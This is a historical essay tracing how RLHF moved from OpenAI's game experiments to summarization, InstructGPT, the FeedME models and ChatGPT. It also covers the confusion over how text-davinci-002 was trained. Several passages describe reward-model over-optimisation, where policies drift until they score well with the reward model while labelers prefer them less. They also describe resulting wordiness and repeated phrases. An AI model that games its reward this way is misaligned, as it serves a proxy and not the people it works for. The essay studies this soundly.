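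Ziegler and colleagues write that they are following two papers led by Natasha Jaques in using the penalty, which didn't come from the 2017 paper. The earlier of the two is *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016, cited by Ziegler and colleagues under the 2017 date of its conference version). Jaques, Gu and their colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, MIT, Cambridge and other institutions, wanted to improve computer-generated melodies. A network trained on existing tunes produced music that wandered, so they used reinforcement learning to reward it for obeying rules of music theory. They knew that the rules didn't fully describe good music, and they penalised the network for moving away from what it had learned from real tunes. They also applied the method to strings that describe drug-like molecules.

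Their objective was

average of r / c − KL(q, p),

where q is the new network, p is the original one and c is a constant. Multiplying through by c gives the objective above with c in the role of β, so mathematically it is the same penalty. Much of the rest was different. The rewards were hand-written rules with no human feedback, and the learning algorithms were variants of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible next note. Jaques and colleagues in turn connect their method to KL control, a branch of control theory with papers going back to at least 2007.

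The second paper, from 2019, used a similar method to train dialogue systems on implicit human preferences. Ziegler and colleagues credit these two papers specifically with the constraint that keeps the policy near the pretrained model. Their contribution was to combine that constraint with a reward model trained on human choices and a large pretrained language model. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty in 2026.

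### Better labels, better summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, focused on a single task, summarizing Reddit posts, and on the quality of the labels. They replaced online collection with large batches of comparisons sent to labelers, and retrained the models between batches. They managed the labelers closely, providing paid training, a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers. On a test set of pairwise comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

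The GPT-3-style models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Unlike most of the 2019 models, each policy began with supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries. The researchers collected 64,832 comparisons. They also separated the policy from the value network, the part of PPO that predicts how much reward to expect. When the two shared parameters, early updates to the value network could damage what the policy had learned in pretraining.

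Labelers preferred the smaller RLHF model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The larger RLHF model did better still, though partly because it wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered its win rate against the human-written summaries by about five points, to about 65%. Labelers gave its summaries the top mark for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human-written summaries and 20% for those of the supervised model of the same size. Without any training on news, the larger RLHF model summarized CNN and Daily Mail articles almost as well as a model fine-tuned on them.

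This time the researchers measured over-optimisation directly. They trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Lowering β from 0.10 to 0.07 and then 0.05 increased the drift from 3.8 to 9.4 and then 19.0 units of KL divergence. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, labelers liked them less even though the reward model predicted they would like them more, and eventually its predictions became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. The most extreme policy had drifted by about 250 units. The final models used β = 0.05 and drifted by 18 and 14 units. The penalty formula doesn't determine the right value of β, so researchers have to find it by testing the results with people.

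Christiano later called this "production-ready". That may have been true of the procedure, which now worked reliably enough to beat human-written text on a subjective task, but the model was narrow. About two-thirds of its training posts concerned relationships, and the researchers recommended a thorough study of possible harms before anyone put such models into products for users. The procedure also required a lot of computing and labor. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), and the comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time.

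As with InstructGPT, Stiennon and colleagues did not test RLHF against a supervised model whose training examples took as many labeler hours. They say they could not afford to. Their results therefore show that RLHF beat imitation of ordinary Reddit summaries, but not that collecting comparisons was the best use of the labelers' time.

### Did the language work descend from the 2017 paper?

The link between the 2019 and 2020 papers is easy to establish. Stiennon and colleagues describe their 2020 approach as similar to the 2019 one, name that approach's shortcomings and list their changes to it. Daniel Ziegler and Nisan Stiennon were also lead authors on both papers. The step from games to language needs testing, because OpenAI could in principle have arrived at RLHF for text without the 2017 paper.

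If a method passes from one project to another within a company, the papers should share authors, though shared authors alone don't prove that it did. The 2019 paper shares Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown with the earlier paper on games and robots. But Brown and Amodei are also listed first and last on the GPT-3 paper, so they might well have joined any OpenAI project on language models. Christiano's role is better evidence, because he is not listed on the GPT-3 paper but was the contact for the 2019 paper and led the team behind the 2020 one. An independent project on summarization would have had less reason to put the first author of the games and robots paper in charge.

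The citations are stronger evidence in the paper by Ziegler and colleagues than in the other. Ziegler and colleagues say they follow the 2017 paper in asking people to pick the best of several outputs. They open with the general problem of tasks that only human judgement can define, note that earlier work with deep networks had covered only fairly simple simulated environments, and present language as the next place to try the method. They describe their results as coming from "straightforwardly applying reward learning to language generation". If they had started from the problem of bad summaries, they would more likely have opened with the weaknesses of automatic scores for summaries.

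Stiennon and colleagues begin there. They cite the 2017 paper once, as part of "a related line of research" on simulated environments, and trace their reward model to methods for ranking search results. Someone who read only the 2020 paper could reasonably conclude that it drew little on the work on games. The connection is visible only through the 2019 paper, so counting direct citations of the 2017 paper will underestimate its influence.

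Reused components give a more mixed picture.

| | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose between | two video clips | four texts | two summaries |
| The policy starts from | random behaviour | pretrained GPT-2 | a supervised summarizer |
| Learning algorithm | A2C or TRPO | PPO | PPO |
| KL penalty | no | yes | yes |
| New labels arrive | throughout training | throughout training, for summaries | in large batches |

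All three teams fitted a neural reward model to human choices and then ran reinforcement learning against it. This is the core of RLHF, but by itself it is only weak evidence that one project descended from another, because an independent team could have assembled the same design from older work. Florian Böhm and colleagues, for example, trained a reward model on human ratings of summaries and optimised a policy against it at about the same time as Ziegler and colleagues. The use of PPO doesn't show descent from the 2017 paper either, because OpenAI researchers, including Radford, published PPO a month after that paper, and any reinforcement learning project at the company might have used it.

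Both teams collected comparisons online, during training. In 2017, this helped to avoid failures such as the endless rallies in Pong. The 2019 team initially thought online collection would be crucial and built a complicated system for it. They even used the same fast labeling for experiments that didn't need it, which they later regretted. This looks like a habit carried over from the earlier project, although anyone worried about a reward model judging unfamiliar outputs might have made the same choice. The team doesn't seem to have carried over the use of comparisons, however. An early version of the 2019 project asked labelers for ratings from 1 to 10, although the 2017 team had already found comparisons more consistent than scores. The 2019 team dropped the ratings because they were inconsistent and drifted over time.

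Christiano's post is the most direct evidence connecting the two projects, and it would be very surprising if the language work had started independently. In this account, one person finished the game experiments, planned a language version, tried it within months and later led the team that made it work. However, Christiano was defending his own work, up to six years after the events and two months after ChatGPT came out. People tend to remember their past work as more continuous than it was.

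The post could be biased in either direction. Many of its intended readers worried about AI and saw a connection with ChatGPT as closer to an accusation than a compliment. Christiano argues that RLHF had mattered little commercially up to then, so the temptation was to understate the importance of the research rather than to invent its history. He also describes a failed prototype and missed deadlines, and credits Irving with greater conviction about language, all of which someone polishing a reputation could have left out.

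Earlier documents confirm parts of the post's account. The 2020 paper lists Christiano as team lead and credits Irving with guidance on earlier versions of the project. The 2019 paper, published three years before ChatGPT, gives debate and amplification, another of Christiano's proposals for supervising advanced AI, as reasons to bring human feedback to language, which matches the motives in the post. In December 2021, Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, introduced Christiano as someone who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team. These records are less independent than they look, since Christiano helped write both papers and may have supplied the podcast biography, but ChatGPT's success could not have influenced any of them.

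The two papers offer no such support for the mid-2017 prototype. The prototype would be the clearest evidence that the language work grew out of the game experiments, because it places an attempt on language within months of them. Even without it, the authorship of the 2019 paper and its explicit statements about method make that origin much more likely than a fresh start. The language work took from the game experiments the practice of learning a reward from human choices and optimising against it. The pretrained model and the KL penalty, which made that practice work on text, came from elsewhere.

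## Did the InstructGPT models on sale in 2022 use the published method?

By 2021 OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 through an API, which let developers use the model in their own software. GPT-3 was an awkward product because it continued text, while customers wanted it to carry out tasks. For example, Jan Leike said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3, when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might bring up gravity, relativity and the Big Bang because it was predicting what would come next on a random web page.

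On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made a set of models called InstructGPT the default on its API. It had trained these models with FeedME, which uses no reward model and no reinforcement learning. In March, a paper by Ouyang and colleagues described how to train InstructGPT with RLHF, and many readers wrongly concluded that developers were paying for models trained that way.

### The data and the labelers

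The paper's method has the three steps described earlier, and each step had its own set of prompts.

| Training step | Prompts written by labelers | Prompts from API users | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | an example answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | a ranking of four to nine answers |
| PPO | none | 31,144 | nothing |

Labelers had to write the first prompts themselves because GPT-3's users rarely sent it instructions. In January 2021, a year before the announcement, OpenAI released an instruction-following model trained on demonstrations alone, without reinforcement learning. It then collected the prompts that people typed into this model on the Playground, its web page for trying out models. OpenAI later described the model as an earlier version of InstructGPT.

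OpenAI hired the labelers through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, choosing those who did well on a screening test about sensitive content. To save money, it usually had only one person rank each set of answers. The researchers also recruited a second group, who took no screening test and supplied no training data. They agreed with one another slightly more often than the first group did (77.3% versus 72.6%) and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The results therefore don't depend on the first group's tastes, though both groups were hired through Scale AI and Upwork.

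During training, the labelers put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They therefore graded the models partly on criteria that the training had not emphasised.

### One reward model and an extra term

The researchers used a single reward model, with 6 billion parameters, for policies of every size. A reward model with 175 billion parameters was sometimes unstable in training and would have made PPO require much more compute.

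The comparisons from a ranking overlap. If a labeler ranks nine answers, each answer appears in eight of the 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning that it learned the training examples too closely to judge new ones well. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging the penalty over them. This also reduced computation, because the model scored each answer only once.

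"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" tested whether the reward model had merely learned the habits of particular labelers. It split the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time and the familiar groups' choices 72.4% of the time, about as well as one labeler's choices predicted another's.

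PPO had a side effect. The policies got worse at some tasks that GPT-3 had handled better, including answering questions about a passage and translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would avoid any technique with a high one. Their remedy was to keep some of the original training going during reinforcement learning, so that the policy maximised

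average of [r(x, y) − β · log (π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ · average of log π(z).

The first average is the penalised reward from the summarization work, taken over the policy's own answers y to users' prompts x, with the supervised model π_SFT as the reference. The second is taken over passages z from ordinary web text and rises when the policy assigns them higher probability. The constant γ sets the weight of this second average. The researchers used β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8.

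In the paper, "InstructGPT" means this version, called PPO-ptx, unless otherwise specified. Labelers liked it about as much as plain PPO. It overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, but still trailed on translation and on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and DROP. Using a larger KL penalty instead cut the reward substantially and never fully restored the SQuAD and DROP scores.

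Training the largest model this way took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day). Training the supervised model took 4.9, and training GPT-3 had taken 3,640.

### How much came from demonstrations and how much from PPO?

Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at every size. They preferred even the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. Plain GPT-3 ranked last. Putting a well-chosen set of examples before each request improved its results, supervised fine-tuning improved them further, and PPO produced the best models.

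The sizes of those improvements are harder to estimate, but a comparison with FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks phrased as instructions, helps with part of the problem. OpenAI fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection. Against OpenAI's own supervised model, the FLAN version won 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 version won 26.8%. All three models learned by imitation, so most of the difference probably came from the data. Classification and question answering are common in public collections because computers can grade them, but they made up only about 18% of what API customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Training on about 13,000 demonstrations of tasks closer to customers' requests produced a better model than training on about a million public examples, at least on a test drawn from the same source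 as OpenAI's own training prompts.

InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78% of the time and the T0 model 79% of the time in direct comparisons. Both rates are lower than they would be if leads on the Bradley–Terry scale added up. On that scale, InstructGPT led the supervised model by 1.0 point, and the supervised model led the FLAN model by about 0.9. A combined lead of 1.9 points implies a win rate of 87% against the FLAN model, rather than 78%.

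The same problem affects any attempt to divide InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 between demonstrations and PPO. That rate implies a lead of about 1.7 points. Subtracting the 1.0 point between the supervised model and InstructGPT leaves 0.7 for the demonstrations, but if direct comparisons understate large gaps, as they did with FLAN, the demonstrations contributed more than that. InstructGPT also beat GPT-3 with a good prompt only 71% of the time, compared with 73% against the supervised model, which was supposedly the stronger opponent. The results support substantial gains from both demonstrations and PPO, but they don't show precisely how much each contributed.

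The researchers trained the supervised model for 16 passes through the demonstrations and used the reward model to choose the final version, so it had already benefited a little from the human rankings. The PPO policies started from a different supervised model, trained for two passes with some web text mixed in. The 73% figure therefore compares a supervised model and an RLHF model that were each tuned to do well, which is more useful to a company choosing between methods than a comparison of InstructGPT before and after PPO would be.

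InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time on tasks that required sticking to a supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. In the March 2022 version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues also reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In the conference version, they wrote only "more often" and thanked two of the test's creators for pointing out that its automatic scoring had exaggerated the gains. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but showed no improvement in toxicity without that request and no improvement in bias.

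### "Similar but slightly different"

OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), presented the models on sale as products of this research. Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike, who wrote it, were also the paper's team leads. They called RLHF the "core technique" for training InstructGPT, explained the three steps and reported the preference results. They also described the release as the first time OpenAI had applied its alignment research to its product. The first work they cited as part of that research was the 2017 paper on games and robots.

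But according to a footnote to the sentence about the new default models, the models on the API were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method" that OpenAI would describe in a forthcoming publication. OpenAI's *InstructGPT Model Card* (2022), a summary of the model's uses and limits, included a similar notice.

OpenAI eventually published a description in its documentation, on a page called the model index for researchers. The page listed text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, the largest InstructGPT models on the API, and two smaller models under FeedME, and text-davinci-003 under PPO with a reward model. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* drew the same distinction from the index and called text-davinci-003 a "true" RLHF model.

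| Model | Built on | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Early InstructGPT, January 2021 | GPT-3 | demonstrations only |
| InstructGPT in the paper | GPT-3 | demonstrations, reward model, PPO |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | reward model and PPO |

OpenAI also first made the name GPT-3.5 public in the index. Until then, outsiders generally didn't know that text-davinci-002 had a different base model from its predecessor, so anyone comparing it with the original GPT-3 was measuring two changes at once.

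Accounts differ on when the index appeared. A participant in a later forum discussion dated it to October 2022, but people searching for this information in mid-November hadn't found it, and text-davinci-003 didn't come out until late November, a few days before ChatGPT. OpenAI may have published an early version and added to it. The company has since taken the page down, and it survives only in a web archive. This is weak evidence for such an important fact, although several people quoted the page while it was still up.

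### How FeedME differs from RLHF

The InstructGPT project had already produced almost everything FeedME needed. Labelers on that project gave each answer a quality score from 1 to 7 before ranking the answers. OpenAI could build a FeedME training set from the answers that scored 7 and the human-written demonstrations, then train a model to imitate them.

The mathematics shows why "similar" was a reasonable word. Imitation changes the model's parameters in the direction

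average of ∇ log π(y|x), over the answers in the training set,

while the simplest kind of reinforcement learning uses

average of R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x), over the policy's own answers.

If the reward R is 1 for an answer that scored 7 and 0 for every other answer, the formulas match apart from the source of the answers and a constant factor. Some researchers would count FeedME as reinforcement learning in this sense.

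A PPO policy gets feedback on its own latest mistakes, while a FeedME model learns from a fixed collection of answers that other models and people wrote. FeedME also makes less use of the labelers' judgements, because an answer that scored 6 has no effect on the model, just like one that scored 1.

"Slightly different" is harder to defend, because although the data barely changed, FeedME left out the reward model and the reinforcement learning, the two parts that make a method RLHF in the narrow sense.

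### Blaming RLHF for a model that didn't use it

A researcher who writes as janus documented strange behaviour in text-davinci-002 in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which the AI safety company Conjecture published on 8 November 2022. The original title ended with "due to RLHF".

"Mode collapse" here means a drastic bias towards particular outputs. When janus asked text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real, it repeatedly replied, in nearly the same words, that the question had no one answer. It often gave the next word a probability of more than 99%. The original GPT-3 gave varied replies. Asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, GPT-3 chose fairly evenly, slightly favouring 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When the prompt described a roll of a fair die, text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number.

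The post also describes "attractors", endings that the model reached from many starting points. When janus rewrote part of the answer about bugs and let the model continue, it often returned to the conclusion that everyone must decide for themselves. Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often, changed little when the increase was moderate and produced nonsense when it was large.

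Eleven days after publication, janus posted a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. Several credible sources had said that OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF. The observations still stood, but janus told readers to replace "RLHF" with "mystery method" throughout. janus did not find the footnote in OpenAI's announcement until the day of the correction, almost ten months after the footnote appeared.

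The error lasted that long partly because the models on the API and the models in the paper were both called InstructGPT, so readers who looked up how OpenAI had trained the API models found the paper. Journalists and businesses repeated the connection. InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces InstructGPT Language Model to Follow Human Instructions* (2022) reported that OpenAI had used RLHF to fine-tune GPT-3 and had made the result its new default. Even Scale AI, which had supplied labelers for the project, repeated it. Its *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (2022), a write-up of a talk by the paper's first author, Long Ouyang, referred readers to the announcement and the paper to learn how OpenAI had developed its default models.

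According to janus, dozens of people heard about the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" over several months and none objected, which also seemed to confirm that the model was trained with RLHF. The acknowledgements in *Mysteries of mode collapse* thank people at OpenAI for useful discussions. But these people's failure to object was weak evidence, because they might well have stayed quiet if the claim was false. Some may not have known how the company trained that particular model, and others may not have felt free to say.

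Finally, RLHF was a plausible cause of the behaviour, and people treated that as evidence that it was the actual cause. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for outputs that score well and does little to preserve variety. Over-optimised RLHF models had already produced repetitive summaries and the story about wedding parties.

People still disagree about how much of this was OpenAI's fault. In a 2025 forum exchange, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, one participant called it a definitive case of lying. Another replied that OpenAI had never explicitly equated the two models, and that individual researchers had tried to clear up the confusion even though the company did little. The first participant then asked whether anyone could name a reader who had avoided the mistake before the index appeared. "Lying" seems too strong, since OpenAI disclosed a difference on the first day. But the main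 text of the announcement was misleading, and readers could not tell from the footnote that OpenAI had dropped the reinforcement learning.

### What the matching records could not show

Before the correction, the evidence for RLHF in text-davinci-002 looked excellent. OpenAI had published a paper on RLHF, and the paper's team leads had announced the product, which used the same name and human data. All of this should have been true if OpenAI had put the paper's model on sale, so each match was a test that the hypothesis had to pass.

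But every match was about as likely if OpenAI had trained the product with FeedME as if it had used RLHF, so more such matches would hardly have changed the odds. The records established that the product came from the InstructGPT project, but only a record about the algorithm could show whether OpenAI trained it with RLHF.

The footnote was such a record, though a vague one. Suppose a reader started out 90% confident that the product used RLHF. OpenAI might have written the same footnote about an RLHF model with a small change, such as a newer reward model, so the footnote's probability might be 0.2 if the product used RLHF and 0.6 if it used something else. With these invented numbers, the odds in favor of RLHF fall from 9:1 to 3:1, and the reader's confidence falls to 75%. A careful reader could still have thought RLHF more likely than not, but should have stopped treating it as a fact.

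The index is much stronger evidence against the hypothesis that OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. It lists that model under FeedME and another under PPO, which OpenAI would have had little reason to do if text-davinci-002 had used RLHF. Assuming that listing had a probability of 0.01 if the model used RLHF and 0.9 if it didn't, confidence in the hypothesis drops from 75% to about 3%.

OpenAI's broader claim is still correct. The models on sale in January 2022 did come out of its research on human feedback, because they used the project's demonstrations and ratings. They are evidence that training on human feedback had reached customers by then, but not that RLHF had. The first OpenAI language model on the API that the index listed under PPO is text-davinci-003.

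### RLHF at second hand

However, models trained with RLHF may have written some of the answers that scored 7. When a commenter on the correction asked which models produced the samples, Leike answered that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. His answer leaves open whether any of those models had gone through PPO.

The paper makes it likely that some had. Ouyang and colleagues write that most of the answers in their comparison data came from supervised models and some from PPO models. Since OpenAI trained the API models on the same human feedback data, FeedME probably included answers from both. Selecting for top scores would also favour the better models. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rated answers came from PPO models and 30% of those scored 7, while only 15% of the other 900 did. PPO models would then have written 30 of the 165 selected answers,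 or 18%, although they wrote only 10% of the total. (These numbers are invented too.)

In that case, text-davinci-002 learned partly by imitating the results of RLHF, and the original post could have been partly right about the cause. The same commenter pointed out that RLHF might have produced the strange habits in an earlier model, and that text-davinci-002 might then have picked them up through fine-tuning.

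In March 2023, researchers at Conjecture tested the connection in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* by giving text-davinci-003 some of the same prompts. The strong preference for 97 had disappeared. If answers from RLHF models had caused the collapse, a model trained directly with RLHF should have shown it too, so the researchers suspected some other part of text-davinci-002's training. They suggested that RLHF helps preserve variety through its KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks.

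The test was small, and prompts written in other formats showed no clear pattern. One commenter objected that it measured the wrong thing, because a model can vary its wording from one token to the next and still end every story at a wedding. In this commenter's experience, text-davinci-003 was much harder than text-davinci-002 to steer toward different kinds of poem. The researchers noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published after they wrote their post, showed that RLHF made that model's probabilities less reliable. RLHF may well reduce variety, but text-davinci-002 was never good evidence that it does. By that time, four months after the correction, several newer posts had assumed the link between RLHF and mode collapse.

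## How did that research become ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the project, gave the most detailed account of its origins in a May 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. He described two lines of work inside the company, one that produced the instruction-following models on the API and another on a chat assistant that grew out of a research system called WebGPT. The team eventually mixed the data from both and used it to train a model from the GPT-3.5 series.

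### WebGPT

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. The model typed commands into a text-based browser to search, follow links and save quotations. It then wrote a paragraph-length answer that cited the passages it had saved. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a section of Reddit where people ask for simple explanations.

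GPT-3 couldn't use the browser's commands at first, so contractors supplied about 6,000 demonstrations. They also supplied about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. The references made these comparisons practical because labelers could check an answer against its sources without researching the subject themselves. Schulman told TalkRL podcast host Robin Chauhan in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, that one comparison might still take half an hour. Labelers also rated each answer for qualities such as coherence and accuracy, but the team trained only on the overall verdict because the extra ratings barely helped.

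The researchers trained a supervised model on the demonstrations and a reward model on the comparisons, then tried two ways of using the reward model. One was PPO with a KL penalty, taken from the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the supervised model writes several answers and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's parameters, but it takes more computation per question.

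Labelers preferred the PPO model to the supervised model 58% of the time, and they preferred the best of 64 answers from the supervised model to a single one 68% of the time. Combining the two methods added little, and careful tuning of the supervised model had already closed much of its original gap with PPO. The final version of WebGPT therefore used a reward model but no reinforcement learning. Labelers preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. WebGPT gave its team experience in collecting comparisons and training reward models, but its results were weak evidence for using PPO.

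### From questions to conversations

WebGPT took one question and gave one answer. Schulman told Patel that people who get an answer usually want to ask a follow-up question, and that a model should sometimes ask what the person means when a question is ambiguous. After the first version, he said, it was clear that the next one should be conversational. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that WebGPT's "conversational interface" inspired the team, but this fits the paper less well because Nakano and colleagues describe no conversation.

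The team built the new assistant on GPT-3.5, which finished training in early 2022, and worked on the assistant for most of that year. They soon noticed that it was good at helping with code. It could still browse the web, but the model could already supply so much information on its own that browsing came to seem less interesting. Google had published papers on two chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, which Schulman saw as mainly for fun uses such as playing a character.

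Meanwhile, the instruction-following models were OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort because they were the ones customers used. When GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, OpenAI first fine-tuned it with the same methods. The results were unreliable but sometimes amazing, and people at the company forgot about chat for a while. Schulman's team kept working on it and eventually mixed the instruction and chat data. He gave no date for this, but judging by the order of his account, it happened after August.

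Schulman also found that chat was easier to label. Being asked to complete a text "in a nice or helpful way" confused both the model and the labelers, whereas most people have some idea of how a helpful robot should behave. According to The Verge, the team considered narrowing the assistant to a tool for meetings, writing or coding, but Schulman argued for keeping it general. About two weeks before the end of November, he decided to launch it.

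### What OpenAI disclosed at the launch

OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT as a "sibling model" to InstructGPT. The company wrote that it had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, using the same methods as for InstructGPT but with "slight differences in the data collection setup". Any claim by OpenAI that two training methods were almost the same deserves some suspicion after the confusion over text-davinci-002, but this one is much more specific than the January footnote because OpenAI explained the differences and named the algorithm.

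For supervised fine-tuning, human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could use suggestions from a model. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT dataset into dialogue and mixed it with these conversations. To collect data for the reward model, trainers talked to the chatbot. The researchers picked one of its messages at random and generated several alternatives, which the trainers ranked. The team then used PPO to train the policy against the reward model, and repeated this process several times.

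Ranking single messages avoided a problem that Schulman had described to Chauhan. In the InstructGPT work, each task was a single decision, in which the model received a prompt, wrote an answer and got a reward. A conversation is a series of decisions, and he expected OpenAI to need a somewhat different method if the reward came only at the end. But in the RLHF objective, the prompt x can be the entire conversation so far and the answer y can be the next message. The reward model can then score each message separately, so the existing method still works. OpenAI didn't state this explicitly at the launch, but it fits the way the team collected rankings. In an April 2023 interview for UC Berkeley, Schulman also told Kara Manke that training taught the models only to produce a single message that a human reader would approve of.

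A reward for one message doesn't reflect how the conversation goes afterward. The benefit of a clarifying question comes a turn later, so the model learns to ask one only if labelers like the question itself. The need for clarifying questions had been one of Schulman's reasons for moving to chat, and Jan Leike later said that the team wanted the training, among other things, to get the model to ask follow-up questions about unclear requests. Yet OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that its models usually guessed what the user meant. Scoring messages one at a time may partly explain this, but OpenAI didn't give a reason.

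### Do the accounts agree?

Three months after the launch, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of ChatGPT's builders for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* in MIT Technology Review: Schulman, Leike, the scientist Liam Fedus and Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy. Fedus said they had started from the same language model as InstructGPT and used a similar methodology, with some conversational data and small changes to the training process. Leike said a large group of people had compared responses, and much of the data was the same kind as InstructGPT's.

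All of this is consistent with the launch post. But Fedus's statement alone wouldn't show that ChatGPT used RLHF, because by then the name InstructGPT covered both FeedME and PPO models. Leike's description of people comparing responses more strongly suggests a reward model, though it leaves out what the team did with the comparisons.

The evidence for which algorithm OpenAI used to train ChatGPT comes mainly from two statements. The launch post names PPO. The other statement is from Schulman, whom Patel asked whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. While discussing what someone would need to do without reinforcement learning, Schulman mentioned that his own team had used it. Nobody had questioned this, so he had little reason to insist on it. He also recalled another instruction-following model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning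 and released a little before ChatGPT. That description fits text-davinci-003 and agrees with the archived model index.

Even people who built the models can get such details wrong. In the TalkRL interview, Schulman, who co-authored the InstructGPT paper, described InstructGPT as the model that people could try on OpenAI's website and said the project had trained it with a reward model and reinforcement learning. The largest InstructGPT models available there at the time were FeedME models, so he was repeating the common mistake. He had also told Chauhan that he wasn't a core contributor to InstructGPT. His statements about ChatGPT deserve more weight because he led that work.

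Jacob Hilton, who jointly led WebGPT and appears in ChatGPT's credits, gives another reason for caution. He wrote *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (Hilton, 2022) as an OpenAI employee. In March 2026, he added a warning to the post that the company and its leadership have "a strong tendency to make misleading statements".

We can allow for that, again with invented numbers, by starting at even odds that ChatGPT's training included RLHF. If we assume OpenAI would have named PPO in the post with probability 0.95 if it used RLHF and 0.1 if it didn't, the post raises the probability of RLHF to about 90%. The 0.1 assumes quite a dishonest company. If Schulman's passing remark was five times as likely if the team used reinforcement learning than if it didn't, the probability rises to about 98%. A false account would also have had to survive years of interviews with several people who knew the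 truth, some of whom later left for competitors.

ChatGPT's habits are weaker evidence. OpenAI admitted that the model was wordy and kept repeating that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. It blamed over-optimisation and trainers' preference for longer answers. Leike told Heaven that nobody had deliberately added the repeated phrase and that human raters had ranked it highly. RLHF tends to go wrong in this way, and Schulman had warned about the preference for long answers before the launch. But imitating top-rated answers could also have spread a phrase that raters liked.

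The WebGPT connection is less well documented than the use of RLHF. OpenAI didn't mention WebGPT in the launch post, nor did the builders in the interviews that Heaven published. The connection appears in Schulman's 2024 account and in The Verge, which interviewed Fedus, the researcher Christina Kim and others that year. The mixing of the two datasets is better documented because the launch post also describes it. The claim that browsing became less important rests only on Schulman's account.

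Accounts also differ on how many people had tested the chatbot. Schulman told Manke it was 30 or 40 friends and relatives, while The Verge reported about 50.

A more important error is that Heaven's magazine article describes the January 2022 InstructGPT as a version of GPT-3.5, when OpenAI had built it on GPT-3. The mistake is understandable, since Fedus's remark about a shared language model is true of the later InstructGPT models. But it hides a change of base model between the InstructGPT paper and ChatGPT, which could account for some of the improvement.

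### The people and the two teams

The launch post credits 87 people, 16 of whom had also co-written at least one of the five papers below.

| Paper | Number of authors | Authors also credited on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 6 | Leike |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 8 | none |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 9 | Ouyang, Lowe, Voss |
| Nakano and colleagues, 2021 | 18 | Schulman, Hilton, Kim, Ouyang, Cobbe, Hesse, Jain, Kosaraju, Chess |
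| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | 20 | Ouyang, Lowe, Leike, Schulman, Hilton, Agarwal, Almeida, Slama, Wainwright |

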